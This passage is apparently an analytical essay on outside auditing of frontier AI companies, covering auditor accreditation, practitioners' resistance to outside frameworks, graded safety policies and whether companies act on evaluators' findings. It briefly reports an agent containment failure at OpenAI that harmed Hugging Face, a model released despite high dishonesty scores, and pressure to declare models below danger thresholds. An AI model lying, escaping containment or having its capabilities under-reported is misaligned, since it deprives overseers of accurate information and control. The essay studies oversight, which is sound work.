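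A company can also influence a report after the investigation ends. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, a summary of the Reuters investigation, OpenAI altered the structure, tone and emphasis of the Hugging Face report and removed non-public information. The researchers maintained that the main conclusions had not changed, but readers cannot check this without seeing the earlier version.

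### Who decides what counts as an auditor

The accord promises an independent auditor but does not specify who is qualified to be one. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a critical gap. Two developers could both keep the promise even if one hired a demanding evaluator and the other hired the firm that helped design its controls. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts, defined criteria and independent reviews of the evaluators' work.

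Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments, so she would benefit if customers came to expect accreditation. Her argument still holds, and people without her commercial interest have made similar ones. In January, *Frontier AI Auditing* proposed an accreditation programme and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. The nonprofit would be modelled on the PCAOB, which supervises the auditors of American public companies. The government would approve its standards, but it could update them at the pace of the private sector.

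Nobody has set up such an accrediting body for frontier AI, though Illinois's future audit requirement and California's auditor registry will add some legal rules. Choosing its standards would be difficult because the work requires two kinds of expertise. Desai points out that technical evaluators understand how models behave, while professional auditors are better at checking an organisation's controls and records. An accreditor that relied on financial auditing practices could favour firms that know little about models. One run by today's evaluators would face complaints like those of David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, who questions METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

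### Did the incidents open a policy window?

*Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), political scientist John Kingdon's study of policymaking in Washington, describes how old proposals suddenly become popular. Kingdon distinguished three "streams" that develop largely separately. In one, officials come to see some conditions as problems; in another, specialists work out proposals; in the third, the political mood changes. A "policy window" opens when a crisis or a political change gives advocates a chance to bring the streams together. Windows often close quickly, so people with a finished proposal have an advantage over those who start writing after the window opens.

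Much of 2026 fits this account. The specialists had a detailed proposal by January, and the incidents gave companies and officials a visible problem. The politics favoured a voluntary solution, since Trump's administration did not want new regulation and the companies were seeking trillion-dollar valuations ahead of possible public offerings. Outside evaluators could reassure people without a law. METR, Apollo and Transluce were also well prepared to do the work described in the auditing paper, because their staff had contributed to it.

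Official interest in outside checks came before the July disclosures. Trump had signed an order on 2 June creating a voluntary process for reviewing some frontier models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Amodei's essay was mainly about the pace of AI development, so the incidents were probably not his only reason for the pledge. Altman's promise on the same day looks like imitation, or at least reluctance to seem less careful than a rival.

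Kingdon was also writing about governments, whereas here companies made the most important decisions, and they can revise their promises without a vote. I think the incidents explain why embedded evaluators became popular in September better than they explain the terms of their access. OpenAI had suffered the most prominent incident but offered less access than Anthropic. If public attention fades, evaluators will have less chance of improving those terms. OpenAI and Transluce have so far stated only a shared intention to do a further assessment of about eight weeks, with broader access, in early 2027.

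## Why practitioners resist or ignore outside frameworks

Outside evaluators have little bargaining power, so their influence depends largely on whether people inside AI companies want to use what they write. Researchers have studied the same problem in medicine for decades. Medical societies and government agencies publish guidelines for treating particular conditions, and many doctors don't follow them.

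*Why Don't Physicians Follow Clinical Practice Guidelines?* (Cabana, Rand and colleagues, 1999) reviewed 76 studies, which included 120 surveys of doctors, and sorted the barriers into three groups. Doctors may not know the guideline, may not accept it, or may not be able to act on it in the clinic.

| Group | Barrier | What a doctor might say | Where at least 10% of doctors reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
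| Knowledge | Lack of awareness | "I didn't know there was a guideline" | 36 of 46 surveys |
| Knowledge | Lack of familiarity | "I've heard of it but couldn't tell you what it recommends" | 28 of 31 surveys |
| Attitudes | Lack of agreement | "It's a cookbook, and my patients differ" | 29 of 47 cases, for specific guidelines |
| Attitudes | Lack of confidence in one's own ability | "I'm not trained to do this" | 15 of 19 surveys |
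| Attitudes | Doubt that it will help | "Patients never listen anyway" | 7 of 8 surveys |
| Attitudes | Habit | "I've always done it the other way" | 14 of 14 surveys |
| Outside constraints | Patients' wishes, clumsy guidelines, time, money, staff, legal risk | "I have ten minutes per patient" | 11 of 17 cases, for lack of time |

The counts can't be used to rank the barriers, because more than half of the surveys covered only one barrier and the doctors were describing their own behaviour. The review is more useful for diagnosing why doctors don't follow a guideline, since a reminder on the screen helps a doctor who forgets the guideline but not one who thinks it is wrong.

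Doctors also objected to guidelines in general more often than to particular ones. In one survey, 85% cited a lack of credibility as a problem with guidelines in general. When surveys asked about a specific guideline, fewer than 10% objected to the people who wrote it. The figures come from different groups of doctors, but they suggest that a complaint about outsiders can sound more serious than it is. When engineers say they distrust outside frameworks, it helps to ask which ones they mean.

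### From awareness to familiarity

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. "Responsible AI" covers fairness, transparency, privacy and safety, mostly in ordinary products. In studies published up to 2022, many developers had not thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work. Later studies found much wider awareness, specialist jobs and more routine testing. One researcher interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they described a shift towards treating AI ethics as important.

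Company policies and laws shaped much of what practitioners knew and cared about. British and American staff often first heard of the subject when their employer announced a policy, while Europeans often traced their knowledge to the EU's data protection law. Privacy, which strong laws protect, came first in all four surveys that asked practitioners to rank their concerns.

Awareness of outside frameworks has grown faster than training in them. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) studied practitioners who evaluate products built on language models. They wanted automated tests but relied heavily on their own intuition, users' comments and expert opinion. Eleven had tried to turn their improvised methods into reusable tools, but most had not got as far as they wanted.

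In *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025), Harvey, Sheng and colleagues found a similar gap between knowing about tools and using them. In the summer of 2024 they interviewed 12 people who test language-model systems for stereotyping and other demeaning treatment of social groups. The interviewees knew of many public datasets and tools, but no more than two of them used any given one.

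Frontier companies are probably aware of outside frameworks, since they attended workshops on the European code and regularly deal with outside evaluators. Lack of awareness may still matter at smaller firms that build products on frontier models. The evidence is also limited in general, because 106 of the 161 studies used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so researchers know far more about what practitioners say than about what they do.

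### Poor fit and weak validity

Everyone Harvey and colleagues interviewed had turned down a public test because it did not suit their system. One needed workplace scenarios, but the available tests used casual conversation. *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reports the same problem among product and policy staff, who made up about half of its 19 interviewees. The interviews took place across the United States in September 2024. A researcher working on safety features said that public benchmarks could not reflect his company's own safety policy. A chief technology officer had found no benchmark for the kind of data his customers cared about, so his company checked outputs by hand.

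The objection that an outside test is a poor fit for a developer's product is sound when the harm depends on the product. A test for racial stereotypes in an American chatbot may miss the insults that matter in a German recruitment tool. The objection is much weaker for the severe risks that frontier safety policies cover. Whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent doesn't depend on whether its developer sells office software or a search engine. The filters around the model vary by product, so the developer needs its own tests for those. But a developer that calls a shared weapons test a poor fit without naming anything the test misses is mainly keeping control over its own assessment.

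Practitioners also doubted that many tests measured what they were meant to measure. One practitioner interviewed by Harvey and colleagues examined a dataset meant to reveal gender bias and found that many of its samples merely contained words about gender. Half of the 12 interviewees were uncomfortable using public datasets because a model might have trained on the answers. A software developer told Hardy and colleagues that many questions in MMLU, a widely quoted test of general knowledge, were irrelevant or wrong. OpenAI's reasons for dropping SWE-bench Verified show that such complaints can be accurate.

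Some of the people who build such tests share the doubts. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks on subjects such as mental health, bias and toxicity. None used published benchmarks in their own safety evaluations. Those in industry relied on user logs, user feedback and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave). Only one regularly updated his benchmark. Another had planned to, but lost interest because he couldn't find out whether anyone was using it. The sample is too small to show how common this is, and participants were recruited mainly through the researchers' own contacts, but these developers had more reason than most to defend published benchmarks.

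A company's private test is not necessarily better than the flawed public test it replaces. Li and colleagues note that companies rarely share their in-house evaluations or let outsiders examine them. Harvey and colleagues' interviewees cared a great deal about validity but seldom considered reliability, which is whether a test gives similar results when repeated. A company has a good case for replacing a flawed public test if it describes the new method and admits its limits. If it keeps the method secret, outsiders can't tell whether the new test is better or just easier to pass.

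Rough tests are still useful. Hardy and colleagues found that a low score could stop a model, but a high score did not guarantee its release. One research engineer called a very bad result a "hammer blow" for a project. A company can therefore treat a bad result on an outside test as a warning without accepting a pass as proof of safety.

### Doubt that the result will matter

Doctors may not follow good advice because its benefits are hard to notice. Cabana and colleagues gave the example of counselling smokers, which raises the share who quit only from about 3% to 5%. A doctor has to counsel 50 smokers for one more to quit, and cannot tell which patient it was. *Why don't physicians adhere to guideline recommendations in practice?* reports that, for 30% of key recommendations, Dutch general practitioners doubted that following them would help patients.

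AI evaluators can also find it hard to know what to do with a result. One person Harvey and colleagues interviewed wanted to know at what point a score becomes a cause for concern. Several others put off measuring any harm they did not already know how to fix. One benchmark developer told Li and colleagues that a bad safety score has no clear consequences, and suspected that companies often publish such benchmarks for publicity.

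Staff can reasonably put off dealing with a minor product flaw that has no known fix and spend the time on something they can repair. Doing the same with a severe risk makes little sense, because the company can always delay the release. An outside author can make a test more persuasive by stating beforehand which score should lead to which action.

### The claim that builders know best

Specialists often write the medical guidelines that general practitioners are supposed to follow. *Breaking new ground*, a paper on asthma guidelines, reports some evidence that general practitioners doubt whether the advice applies to their own practices. AI developers can make this complaint more strongly, because many people who write outside frameworks have never trained a frontier model.

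In *The System of Professions* (1988), the sociologist Andrew Abbott explained such disputes as contests over jurisdiction, the recognised right to deal with a certain kind of problem. Professions claim jurisdiction in law, in public opinion and in the workplace. They compete mainly through abstract knowledge, which lets one group redefine another group's problems as its own. American clergy, for instance, once handled much of people's everyday unhappiness, but neurologists and then psychiatrists took over much of that work by treating unhappiness as a medical matter. A contest may end with one profession in full control, with a division of labour, or with one side reduced to giving advice.

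Abbott divided professional work into diagnosis, inference and treatment. In frontier AI, diagnosis is testing the model, inference is judging from the results how dangerous it is, and treatment is adding safeguards or delaying the release. Companies have let outsiders take part in diagnosis much more readily than in treatment. METR can publish its findings about Anthropic, for example, but it cannot stop Anthropic from releasing a model.

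The developers' claim is strongest where the knowledge comes from running the system, because they can see user logs, failed training runs and odd behaviour that never reaches a published report. Their claim is weaker where a test depends on another field. A policy researcher told Hardy and colleagues that it is very hard to build an evaluation of a task you cannot do yourself. Developers don't learn how to culture a virus, for example, by training a language model. Technical knowledge also doesn't settle how much risk the public should bear. One survey that Deng and colleagues reviewed found that the American public gave transparency, accountability and privacy a higher priority than AI practitioners did.

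Abbott's theory fits frontier AI imperfectly, because AI evaluators are not a licensed profession and many of them want outside help. Harvey and colleagues found that practitioners often wanted to use public tests but couldn't. Forensic examiners themselves defended their methods against outside scientists, whereas Meta refused to sign the European code as a company. Resistance that looks like professional pride in an AI company may come from its lawyers or its launch schedule.

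### Time, secrecy, lawsuits and rivals

Product launches were overriding AI ethics work before most frontier safety policies existed. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom did or had done ethics work at technology companies. *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (2024) summarises the three main barriers they found: companies prioritised launches, ethics was hard to quantify, and frequent reorganisations could cause teams to lose what they had learned.

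Harvey and colleagues' interviewees had more trouble finding and adapting tests than running them. One said their team usually built its own tools because nobody had time to look for existing ones. Most accepted the cost of querying a model many times, although delays sometimes ruled out a tool for monitoring a live product. One organisation wanted about 30 test cases that must never fail, whereas researchers typically offer a large benchmark. Outside authors could help by supplying a short version of their test, typical scores for comparison and parts that a team can swap out.

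Better tests often take more time. The AI safety and ethics researchers surveyed in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) rated lack of time as the greatest barrier to research with human participants, ahead of funding and recruitment. Uplift studies face this time pressure too, even though they could reveal the most about whether AI helps people build weapons.

An engineer with three days left before launch has a good reason to skip a long manual. The company has a weaker excuse, because it sets the launch date. Cabana and colleagues found that lack of time was not a barrier to referring women for mammograms, where someone else does most of the work. A developer can likewise hand a test over to an evaluator, if it gives the evaluator enough time to run it.

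Secrecy is easy to document because it hinders research on practitioners. Harvey and colleagues sent cold emails to 73 practitioners and got one interview. Potential interviewees often declined because of non-disclosure agreements or other confidentiality concerns. One participant could not run customers' data through outside tools, and another had to recreate a dataset because of its licence.

Customers' data, dangerous technical details and unused test questions all deserve protection. One of Li and colleagues' interviewees considered a test question valid only until somebody else sees it. But the need to protect such material doesn't justify hiding an unwelcome result. Staufer and colleagues point out that redaction is a simple and familiar way to protect sensitive details in a report, so a company that withholds a whole report should have to explain why redaction would not be enough.

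There is less direct evidence that fear of legal exposure leads practitioners to resist outside frameworks. Doctors have complained that guidelines encourage litigation, according to *Clinicians' attitudes to clinical practice guidelines*, and an AI company's lawyers can make a similar argument. California can penalise a developer for breaking a promise in its safety framework, but not for promising less. Caution is understandable when the law treats a company that finds and records a problem more harshly than one that never looked, but avoiding a test so that no document can show the company knew of a danger is indefensible.

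Companies that cite competition have the strongest case when they refuse an expensive measure that works only if everyone adopts it, such as a long pause in training. The argument is weak when they leave out how many days an evaluator had, which they could disclose at almost no expense. A company that cites its rivals but opposes rules that would bind them all is probably protecting itself. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed compulsory audits in Illinois, which makes their worries about competitors more believable.

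### Karnofsky's case for early release

Many of these objections assume that a framework should be good before anyone uses it. Holden Karnofsky, who had earlier helped ARC Evals frame responsible scaling policies, argued the opposite in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024). He wanted such policies to develop the way AI products do.

Karnofsky contrasted AI with older industries. Nuclear regulators study a limited set of accidents that could damage a reactor core, and drug regulators usually require trials with predefined measures of health. AI developers face a much wider and vaguer set of risks. To assess the danger from biological weapons, for example, they would need to know which steps of the work a model could help with, which people it could help, and what would stop those people. The most worrying models do not exist yet, so there is no accident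 record to study. Karnofsky thought mature risk management could take decades to develop.

Some people want to hold back AI until that happens, while others want to hold back regulation. Karnofsky found both positions unappealing. He proposed developing commitments about risk the way technology companies develop products, by releasing an early version, seeing what goes wrong and improving it. He called such commitments a sort of "minimum viable product", the industry's term for a first version just good enough to try. He suggested that critics focus less on a framework's lack of rigour and more on how often a company revises it and whether the company lists its open questions and eventually answers them. He wanted companies to move faster by that measure, and more of them to take part.

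Experience supports part of this. Anthropic learned from running its first policy that frequent testing could crowd out better testing, which planning probably wouldn't have revealed. Nuclear risk assessment also began with a flawed version, the Rasmussen report, and engineers improved the method over the next twenty years.

But the Rasmussen report is also the best counterexample to Karnofsky's advice for critics. Harold Lewis's review group attacked the report's rigour, which is exactly what Karnofsky discourages, and the group's findings led the regulator to stop relying on the overall risk figure. Reviewers who had only checked how often the report was revised would have missed its most important faults.

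Products also get much faster feedback than safety frameworks do. Users notice within hours if a chatbot stops working, but a weak safety policy can look adequate for years because catastrophes are rare. Li and colleagues heard in-house evaluation described as an ecosystem that "constantly adapts", which is close to what Karnofsky recommended. Outsiders who cannot see those evaluations cannot tell whether the changes improve them. OpenAI did get clear feedback on its containment of agents in July 2026, but through an incident that harmed Hugging Face. A company also cannot take back stolen model weights the way it can withdraw a faulty software update.

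Companies can also weaken a framework when they revise it. Anthropic's policy would score well on how often it is revised, but one revision removed its central promise. Counting revisions therefore can't distinguish a company that is learning from one that is retreating from its commitments. Checking whether a company has resolved its open questions is more informative, but a company can resolve a hard question by dropping the commitment that raised it.

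Karnofsky's argument is therefore convincing for test methods and much less so for promises. A company should be free to replace a bad benchmark without waiting for a committee. But before it changes the conditions under which it would stop, it should have to publish its reasons and answer criticism from people outside the company. ARC Evals asked for much the same in its original proposal.

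## Whether written commitments change what companies do

A company can explain every change to its safety promises without ever having acted on them. Since 2025, several groups have tried to measure the value of these promises, but their results are easy to misread because they answer different questions. Some researchers grade the text, while others check whether the company follows it. Their findings can differ because a company can follow a vague policy perfectly or ignore an excellent one. Whether following a policy reduces harm is a third question, and the best evidence on that comes from surgery.

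### How good the texts are

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit SaferAI graded the same twelve company policies that METR had surveyed. They used 65 criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and weighted by importance. One criterion is whether the company states the most risk it will accept, for example as a number of deaths from biological weapons. A policy gets 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 50% for moderate detail with important gaps, and 100% only for exemplary treatment. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a firm commitment such as "we will".

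SaferAI's researchers, unlike METR's, graded how fully and firmly each company committed itself. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Microsoft scored 18% and Google DeepMind 20%, though both had all nine of the elements METR looked for.

The scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues deliberately compared a young industry with ones that have had decades of practice. They also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best existing passage on every criterion, so most companies could improve a great deal without inventing anything. The gap was widest in governance, where the median was 20% and a company that copied the best passages would score 75%. Seven of the twelve policies scored zero for internal audit.

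These are grades for documents, so a company can get credit for a danger threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model, or for a promise it doesn't keep. Stelling and colleagues mention that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised in its policy to share evaluation results. SaferAI also helped write the policy of G42, which came third with 24%. The version of Anthropic's policy that SaferAI graded has since been replaced.

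The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) combines policy texts with evidence of conduct. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. They worked from evidence available by 3 June 2026, including a survey that five of the companies answered. Each reviewer decided how to weight the indicators within an area, and the institute averaged the grades.

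The index gave Anthropic a C+ and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, though one passage lists OpenAI's grade as a C+. Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Some of the reviewers' criticisms were about what the companies did. None of the companies had run an uplift study on its flagship model, and OpenAI disclosed that outside testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use.

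The most serious charge is the institute's claim that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy is the best-known case. Suppose a company promises to stop training when a model scores 50 on some test, then changes the promise to "consider stopping if our rivals do" before a model scores 60. An auditor who checked only the current text would find no violation. Anyone measuring compliance therefore has to compare each version of a policy with the one before it.

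Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can add their own safety controls. A different panel might well have given higher grades, but it would have had more trouble dismissing the charge that companies moved the goalposts, because the old and new policies are public. SaferAI's grades do not independently support the index, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for the index's section on safety frameworks.

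### Scoring the White House promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether sixteen companies kept the eight commitments they had made, most of them in 2023. Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company's rewards for reporting security flaws cover its AI systems. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 75.6% of the 480 decisions. The whole team settled the rest.

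A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what the indicator described. The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 76.7%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest at 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores.

Companies did best where they had other reasons to act. All sixteen reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise the models. The average score for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92.2%, but half of the companies made no such models and got most of the points by default. Only Google and Inflection earned the point for empowering their trust and safety teams.

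The commitment to protect model weights had the lowest average. The paper gives it as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, and the difference matches a single inconsistency in Palantir's score, which is 0% in the text but 100% in a chart. Either figure is low, but companies have more reason to say little about security than about any other subject, because revealing which defences they lack could help someone steal a model.

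These scores therefore don't distinguish companies that did nothing from companies that acted but didn't disclose it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the companies had promised to publish evidence only in the commitment on public reporting. The scores also give credit for things companies would have done anyway. A company that already paid outsiders to find security flaws in 2022 would earn the point without changing anything. A study of the commitments' effect would need a record of each company's practice before it signed, or a comparison with similar companies that did not sign.

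Generous scoring creates the opposite problem. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms makes some abuse impossible to detect. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even if the company's other conduct contradicted it. They had little choice, because the White House had never specified what "protecting children" required.

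### The Midas Project's allegations

The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, looks for specific promises that companies have broken. In February 2025, it reported that ten of the sixteen companies that first signed the Seoul commitments had not fulfilled every part of them by the deadline (The Midas Project, 2025). It gave Anthropic the highest grade, a B-, and gave six companies failing grades.

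Its later allegations concern specific models. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes three of the allegations in the table, those about xAI, Google and GPT-5.3-Codex. Forlini's *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026) reported the allegation about missing risk levels.

| Company and model | What the policy promised | What the Midas Project alleges | The company's reply |
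|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, Grok Code Fast 1 | No release if a model lies more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK | xAI released the model with a score of 71.9%, a week after publishing the limit | The limit did not apply to a model for coding |
| Google, updated Deep Think | New evaluations after a material increase in performance | The update scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, but Google published no new evaluation | It ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the old evaluations applied; Google later added that it had done further tests |
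| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | Safeguards against misalignment for models with "High" hacking ability | OpenAI released the model without the required safeguards | The safeguards apply only if the model can also act autonomously for long periods |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 and Astra | A risk level for each new model in four areas, including loss of control | OpenAI published no such levels | OpenAI complies with the law and publishes its results in system cards and safety frameworks |

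The allegation against xAI is the easiest to check, because xAI put a number in its policy and then reported a worse one. xAI's reply could be right if the policy exempted coding models, but Gallagher describes the limit as clear and argues that an AI agent for coding may be more dangerous than a chatbot. The case against Google depends more on inference. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on that newer model. Outsiders can't confirm this or examine the further tests Google mentioned.

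The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is about what OpenAI's policy means. OpenAI wrote in its system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, that it was treating the model as High in cybersecurity and "activating the associated safeguards", although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. Fortune's *OpenAI violated California’s AI safety law* (2026) reports that the company rejected the Midas Project's interpretation but conceded that its own wording was "ambiguous". Outside critics Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler found the wording clear.

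Ambiguity helps whoever interprets the text, which in this case was the company with a model to release. Gallagher adds that OpenAI had no robust way to test for long-range autonomy, the second condition it relied on. A safeguard may never apply if it depends on a result that nobody can measure reliably.

The disagreement over risk levels is partly about which document applies. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 that includes the four areas, but it assessed its new models under the older Preparedness Framework. Capital's Romanian report *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* relays OpenAI's explanation that the older document remains the basis of its approach and the newer one shows how its practices fit the law. The Midas Project objects that the Preparedness Framework has no separate assessment for loss of control. Missing levels in a system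 card do not prove that nobody assessed the risk.

Gallagher faults Anthropic for changing its rules, and cites Holden Karnofsky, who said the old responsible scaling policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced an expensive slowdown. Karnofsky did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result.

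If his account is accurate, the policy was not simply decoupled from the company's work, because it put pressure on the people interpreting the tests. A strict promise may lead a company to build better safeguards, but it may also lead staff to look less hard for the result that would require them. Having someone outside the company decide whether a model has crossed the threshold would reduce that risk.

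### What companies did with outside findings

Stephen Casper and three co-authors took a different approach in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published on 18 November 2026. They looked at problems that outside evaluators had found in frontier models and searched for evidence that the companies had acted on them. This is close to step five on the scale of adoption, at which a result changes a decision.

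They started with 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and narrowed them down in stages.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings | 211 |
| Adverse findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of those, findings with a qualifying company response | 25 |
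| Of those, findings without one | 154 (86.0%) |

An adverse finding had to come from testing or other observation, concern an identifiable model or developer, and describe a possible safety hazard. Casper and his co-authors took their idea of a hazard from the developers' own safety frameworks, so the companies can't easily object that the researchers held them to someone else's idea of danger. They could still dispute how the researchers classified a particular finding.

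A company's action counted as a response only if it was a specific mitigation, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, and was proportionate to the finding. The company also had to document the mitigation publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding.

Suppose an evaluator reports that a chatbot gives dangerous chemistry advice when asked in a rare language, and the company adds a filter for that language. The filter protects users equally however the company discloses it. The response counts if the company credits the report in its next system card, but not if it tells only the evaluator, because the public then has no record. A system card that merely announces "improved multilingual safeguards" would also fail, because readers couldn't connect the change with the finding.

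The 86% is therefore the share of serious findings with no public evidence of a response, not the share that companies ignored. The share that led to some action could be anywhere from 14% upwards. If companies had privately fixed 65 (42%) of the remaining 154 problems, they would have acted on just over half of the 179, but nobody outside the companies can say whether they did. Casper and his co-authors conclude only that there is limited public evidence of consistent responses that outsiders can attribute and verify.

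There are other innocent explanations besides private fixes. A company may have already withdrawn the model, or it may have good reasons to think the finding is wrong. A published rebuttal is a response in the ordinary sense, but on a natural reading of the definition it would not count, because it mitigates nothing. Companies also had only a few months to act on reports from the summer of 2026 before the study appeared.

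Other features of the design could make companies look better than they are. A documented safeguard counts even if it later turns out not to work, and a company may credit an evaluator for a change it had already planned. The study also starts from published findings, but some findings are never published. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that an exit clause in an evaluator's contract can let the developer keep adverse findings secret, so that the public learns only that a review took place. A company that used such a clause would keep those findings out of any later count.

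Most testing also happens inside companies. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations that companies cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal. A company might act quickly on its own staff's findings but neglect an outsider's, perhaps because it trusts its staff more or because they raised the problem before release. The Belfer Center's figure covers only outside findings.

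Apple's security notes list flaws it has fixed and usually name the person who reported each one. An AI company could do the same without publishing the prompt that caused the trouble. Some companies might reply that they patch their models constantly and cannot trace each change to a report, but ordinary software companies manage something similar. A company that says it fixed a problem privately could often earn trust by publishing a sentence or two about the fix.

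There was only slightly more evidence that governments acted. The researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some documented way, but only one case involved binding action.

Casper and his co-authors compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, cannot order anyone to adopt its recommendations. But when it addresses one to the Secretary of Transportation, the secretary must by law accept it, accept part of it or refuse it within 90 days, and give reasons for any refusal. A similar duty to respond for AI developers would let researchers distinguish private fixes and reasoned disagreement from neglect, since the 86% figure currently includes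 all three.

### Surgery and the effect of following a good rule

None of these studies could show whether a company that follows a good safety policy causes less harm. Surgeons have studied a similar question using the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist. It has 19 items over three pauses: before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, the team confirms the patient's identity, checks for allergies and counts the sponges.

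Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals, in cities from Seattle to Ifakara, Tanzania. They compared 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate from 11% to 7%. Many hospitals and health authorities soon adopted the checklist.

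Ontario's government required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 operations. Adjusted rates fell from 0.71% to 0.65% for deaths and from 3.86% to 3.82% for complications. Neither change was statistically significant, although hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly every operation.

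Ontario's staff may have ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Lucian Leape, a doctor known for his work on medical errors, argued this in an editorial that accompanied the Ontario study. Levy, Senter and colleagues (2012) had observed the same problem at an American children's hospital. The hospital's records showed full compliance with the checks before the first cut, but in the 142 operations they observed, teams carried out an average of only about 4 of the 13 items. If Ontario was similar, Urbach and colleagues measured the effect of requiring a checklist and collecting reports about it, rather than the effect of using one.

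Alternatively, the 2009 study may have exaggerated the benefit. It had no comparison group, so other improvements at the same hospitals could explain some of the fall. Staff also knew that researchers were watching. The share of patients who received all six safety measures that Haynes and colleagues tracked rose only from 34% to 57%, which seems a modest change to have nearly halved the death rate.

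How well hospitals were doing beforehand may matter as well. In the four hospitals in poorer countries, the death rate fell from 2.1% to 1.0%, a statistically significant drop. In the four in richer countries, it fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been chance. Ontario's hospitals already had few deaths and may have been doing most of the checks. Their results are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so they don't rule out a small benefit, but they make a halving very unlikely.

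A Norwegian trial helps choose between these accounts. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015) introduced the checklist in surgical units at two hospitals in random order, which makes it harder to attribute the results to some other improvement. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell overall from 1.6% to 1.0%, but this change was not statistically significant. The checklist therefore probably prevents complications when teams actually use it. Ontario's experience suggests that a mandate with self-reported compliance is not enough to make them use it.

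An AI company that certifies its own compliance is in much the same position as an Ontario hospital, but nobody can yet make the before-and-after comparison for AI that Urbach and colleagues made for surgery. They had a clear outcome and enough deaths to count, whereas AI catastrophes are too rare. Researchers could instead study more frequent events, for example by measuring how long outside testers need to get past a model's safeguards, or how often agents take unauthorised actions. They would have to keep the method of detection constant, because otherwise a company that improved its monitoring would appear to have become more dangerous.

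## Civilian and scholarly writing in military doctrine

Ontario's hospitals adopted the surgical checklist because the government required them to report on it. Political scientists have argued for decades about whether armed forces also need outside pressure to change their doctrine, the body of teaching on how officers should fight.

Barry Posen argued in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) that militaries usually resist changes in doctrine, because officers have built their careers on the existing way of fighting and large organisations dislike uncertainty. Change comes when a foreign threat alarms political leaders and they intervene, often with help from a dissenting officer who has the technical knowledge they lack. Posen's best example is British air defence before 1940, when the Royal Air Force's commanders wanted bombers and ministers made them spend more on fighters.

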